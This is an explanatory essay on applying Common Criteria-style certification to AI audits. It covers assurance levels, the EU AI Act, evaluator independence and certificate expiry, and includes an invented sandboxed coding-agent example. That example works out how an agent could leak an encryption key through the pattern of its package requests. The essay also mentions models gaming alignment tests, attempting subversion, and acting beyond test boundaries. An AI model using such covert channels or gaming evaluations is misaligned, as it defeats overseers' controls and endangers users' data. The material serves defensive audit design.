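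The detailed record of a Common Criteria evaluation is confidential too, but a certification body reads it and can reject the laboratory's verdict, so readers of the certification report can rely on two organisations. The AI pilots have no such reviewer, so readers of METR's report have to trust METR. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but belongs to the same organisation.

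### European law and recognition across borders

Under the European Union's AI Act, a Common Criteria certificate could count legally for an AI product. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so the ministry's agent would be high-risk if it made such decisions as well as writing letters. The cybersecurity requirement covers both ordinary intrusions and attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning the training data or crafting inputs that cause mistakes.

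Under Article 42, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it has a certificate from a European cybersecurity scheme whose references have appeared in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate covers. The EUCC is a European cybersecurity scheme, so its certificates could in principle be used for this purpose.

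In practice the certificate would help only in part. If the ministry's vendor claimed only the gate, the login and the audit log, the certificate would support a presumption of conformity on unauthorised access, but not on poisoned training data, because no functional requirement in the security target covers it. Accuracy and robustness remain outside the presumption whatever the certificate covers. To get more from Article 42, vendors would need a protection profile that deals with attacks on learned models.

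Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 was to apply to uses such as benefit decisions from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Vendors should therefore check the current consolidated text before planning around either date.

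General-purpose models fall under different rules. A developer can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories must get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed the code by January 2026.

Outside Europe, no agreement like the CCRA obliges one country to accept another's AI audit. Governments have begun to test models together. Nine participants, including Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, joined an exercise on AI agents announced in July 2025. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* states the aim of developing practices that assessors can use in different jurisdictions. But Chinese law restricts the transfer of important data abroad, and American export controls restrict what foreign auditors may see.

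CCRA members share a detailed methodology but recognise most certificates only up to EAL2. AI auditors have no shared methodology, so mutual recognition of their conclusions seems a long way off. Agreeing on what an audit report must contain would be easier. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that asks evaluators to disclose who they are, what access they had and what they may not publish. Transluce will use it to document its pilot at OpenAI.

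### Reporting depth and result separately

The record of vulnerabilities in certified products gives little support for reading a Common Criteria level as a grade for security. The certificate encourages buyers to read the level that way because only products that pass receive one.

The AALs avoid this problem in principle, because auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer learns more from an AAL-2 audit that finds serious weaknesses than from an AAL-1 audit that finds none, even though the company would prefer to advertise the AAL-1 result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assurance level and the conclusion separately in every report.

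Evaluators can report a mixed result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A certificate that could only record a pass would have left out this disagreement, which matters a great deal to anyone relying on the threshold.

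Companies may still blur the distinction in their marketing by advertising "AAL-2" without mentioning the conclusion. The scheme could require them to state the auditors' main finding whenever they cite the level.

### Letting evaluators challenge the scope

AI companies have kept much of the control over the scope of assessments that vendors have under the Common Criteria. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles that OpenAI published for its assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before the findings are published. In one assessment, METR may set its own priorities, but only within a training run that OpenAI selected.

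An evaluation can miss the main risk if its boundary is in the wrong place. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion, since it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident did involve systems at a stage that release testing does not cover.

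Unlimited scope for evaluators would be hard to reconcile with security and trade secrets. An easier rule is to let them request any access and publish the company's response. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do.

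The Common Criteria could adopt the same idea without changing who decides what is evaluated. For example, a firewall's certification report could state that the laboratory asked to examine the remote-access server and the vendor declined. Buyers cannot learn this from the security target alone.

Evaluators also need a claim that is specific enough to test. Apollo Research's four subjects at OpenAI are a good start. One is the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single confirmed attempt in the company's records would refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building all such evaluations around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. The written claim would then serve the same role as the security target in the Common Criteria.

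### Separating payment from choice

The economic criticism of Common Criteria laboratories applies equally to AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues report a well-known case from financial auditing, in which the energy company Enron, before its collapse, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, 25 million dollars for auditing and 27 million for consulting. Andersen had good reason to keep Enron happy, and was in part auditing arrangements it had helped to design.

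Removing payment does not solve the problem, as the OpenAI pilots show. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI except the cost of computing and office facilities. But OpenAI chose Transluce, approves the staff it sends and decides on requests for more access. The two organisations also intend to agree on a larger assessment in 2027. An evaluator in this position may still worry about losing access.

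Goodfire's arrangement is even less independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. That work may well improve safety, but it should not count as an audit.

A stronger design would keep the company from choosing or directly paying its auditors. Every frontier developer could pay into a common fund that an oversight body uses to assign auditors. Brundage and colleagues discuss such levies, along with payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. They don't yet recommend any of these models because there is little evidence about how well the models work. A pilot could assign two teams to audit the same company, one chosen by the company and one by the oversight body, and compare their findings.

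Choosing evaluators at random would be risky while the field is so small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated organisations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. An independent team without the necessary skills could miss more problems than an experienced team with a conflict of interest.

### Keeping the top level within reach

The small number of EAL7 certificates suggests that a top level needs buyers as well as capable vendors.

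Nobody could carry out an AAL-4 audit in January 2026. Some of the necessary tools do not exist, including reliable ways to prove what a data centre's hardware has been computing. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and treat AAL-3 and AAL-4 as subjects for research and pilots.

A top level that no system has reached can give researchers a target, but it can cause trouble in a law or a contract. A regulator that required AAL-4 would either stop all development or accept something less and call it AAL-4. It would be safer to publish only the levels that at least one independent team has completed, and to add AAL-3 and AAL-4 once evaluators have learned from pilots what they involve. The numbering could still start at the bottom, so that adding higher levels later would not change the meaning of existing ones.

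### Deciding which changes end a certificate

Certifying one exact version works even less well for AI services than for ordinary software, because AI services can change without a visible release. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models during an evaluation, which invalidated earlier results, and have switched to weaker models under heavy load without telling the evaluators.

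One proposal would have every certificate list the conditions on which it rests, such as the model version and safety settings, and lose its status automatically when one of them changes materially. Different claims could stay valid for different periods. A company's procedure for handling incidents might need review once a year, while software would have to monitor a service's behaviour continuously.

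"Materially" is hard to define for AI. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as a material amount, but nobody has agreed how large a change in a model's abilities should require a new audit. Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn does not require a new assessment if the developer specified the change in advance and described it in the first assessment. Vendors of other AI products could likewise agree with auditors beforehand which updates they may make without a new audit.

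Audits can also take place at regular intervals instead of with each release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during a four-week window. Its conclusions have a clear date, and companies cannot avoid the next review by postponing a product launch.

### The case against fixed levels

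Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risk of losing control of AI, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model can score well on an alignment test because it learned during training to do well on such tests.

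If a standard adopted today's tests, companies would optimise for them and certificates could create false confidence. The standard might also become outdated. The Common Criteria went five years between its 2017 and 2022 revisions, and AI capabilities change a great deal in one year. Brundage and colleagues share both worries. They note that inspectors of financial audits have repeatedly found auditors following checklists while missing larger problems, despite long-established standards.

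This is a convincing argument against writing particular tests into the levels. It is a weaker argument against grading access and independence, because people can check those without a settled science of alignment. For example, they can check whether the evaluators could interview staff without the company's approval. A scheme could therefore define its levels by access, independence and reporting, and keep the test methods in a separate document that evaluators revise every few months.

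Cotra's objection to relying on opaque judgement is harder to answer. METR's assessment of Anthropic rests largely on evidence that outsiders cannot see, so other researchers cannot learn from it or find its mistakes. More access would give METR more evidence but might not let it publish more. If so, an AAL-3 audit could be harder for outsiders to check than an AAL-1 audit that used only a public interface. Schemes should therefore state how much of the evidence is public, as well as how much the auditors saw.

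### An illustration: a coding agent

The following product, numbers and certificate are invented. A vendor sells a bank an AI agent that writes software. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine on the bank's network, where it reads the bank's source code, installs software packages and runs tests. The bank worries that a hidden instruction in a package could make the agent send the bank's code to a thief.

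All of the sandbox's network traffic passes through a gate that allows connections only to the vendor's model server and a package mirror on the bank's network.

#### Finding the right claim

The vendor first proposes to claim that the agent can connect only to these two places. The evaluators can confirm this by examining the gate, but they also ask to see the mirror, which the vendor had left outside the boundary. They find that the mirror fetches a fresh copy from a public website whenever the agent requests a package.

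This gives an agent a way to send information out. Suppose the mirror accepts requests for 1,024 (2¹⁰) different packages. Each request can then carry 10 bits of information. An agent could reveal a 256-bit encryption key in 26 requests to anyone who can see the mirror's traffic, and the original claim would still be true.

The vendor changes the mirror to download the whole list of packages every night, whatever the agent has requested. The traffic outside the bank no longer depends on the agent's requests, which is the same property that protected the low side of the one-way device. The vendor can now make a claim about the data itself.

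| Entry | Content of the certificate |
|---|---|
| Claim | During a session, data from the bank's source code leaves the bank's network only for the vendor's model server |
| Covered version | Agent 4.2 with model M, gate 2.0, mirror 1.3 and configuration file 17 |
| Not claimed | That the agent's programs are correct, or that they leak nothing when the bank later runs them outside the sandbox |
| Assumptions | The model server keeps the data confidential; the sandbox software isolates the agent |
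| Evidence | Proof about the gate's code; review of the mirror's code; 3,000 attempts to escape |
| Access | Source code of the gate and mirror, and free choice of attacks; the vendor refused a request to examine the model server |
| Result | The evaluators found no violation of the claim |

#### Testing the claim

For the escape attempts, the evaluators remove the model's usual safeguards, give the agent a fake secret and instruct it to send the secret to a server they control. A failed connection is poor evidence by itself, because the server may have been offline. Patel describes a similar difficulty in ordinary evaluations, where evaluators can tell from a record that a product rejected a connection, but not whether it did so for the right reason. The evaluators therefore check that the server is reachable with the gate switched off, then match each blocked attempt to an entry in the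 gate's log.

If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 similar attempts would succeed. An agent that runs 2,000 sessions a day could still escape twice a day if every session were an attack, so the tests alone are too weak to support the claim. The proof covers every possible request to the gate, and the tests check the proof's assumptions, such as that the sandbox software has no flaws.

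#### When the certificate expires

The agent's model is also a potential attacker, so a more capable model can invalidate old test results even if nothing else has changed. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had seen models act beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests, because of both the test setup and the models' growing abilities.

The expiry rule has to distinguish between kinds of change:

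- If the vendor changes the gate's rules, the permitted connections or the way the mirror updates, the certificate ends immediately.
- If the vendor installs a new model, the proof about the gate remains valid but the escape tests do not. The public entry shows "tests out of date" until the evaluators have repeated them.
- If somebody publishes a way to escape from the sandbox software, the certificate is suspended until the vendor fixes the flaw and the evaluators check the fix.
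- If the vendor installs a security patch that does not affect the gate's rules, the certificate continues for 30 days while the evaluators review the patch.
- Without any of these changes, the certificate ends six months after the last tests.

The 30-day period is a compromise. A faulty patch could make the claim false before anyone reviews the patch, but without this period the bank would have to choose between a certified version and a patched one.
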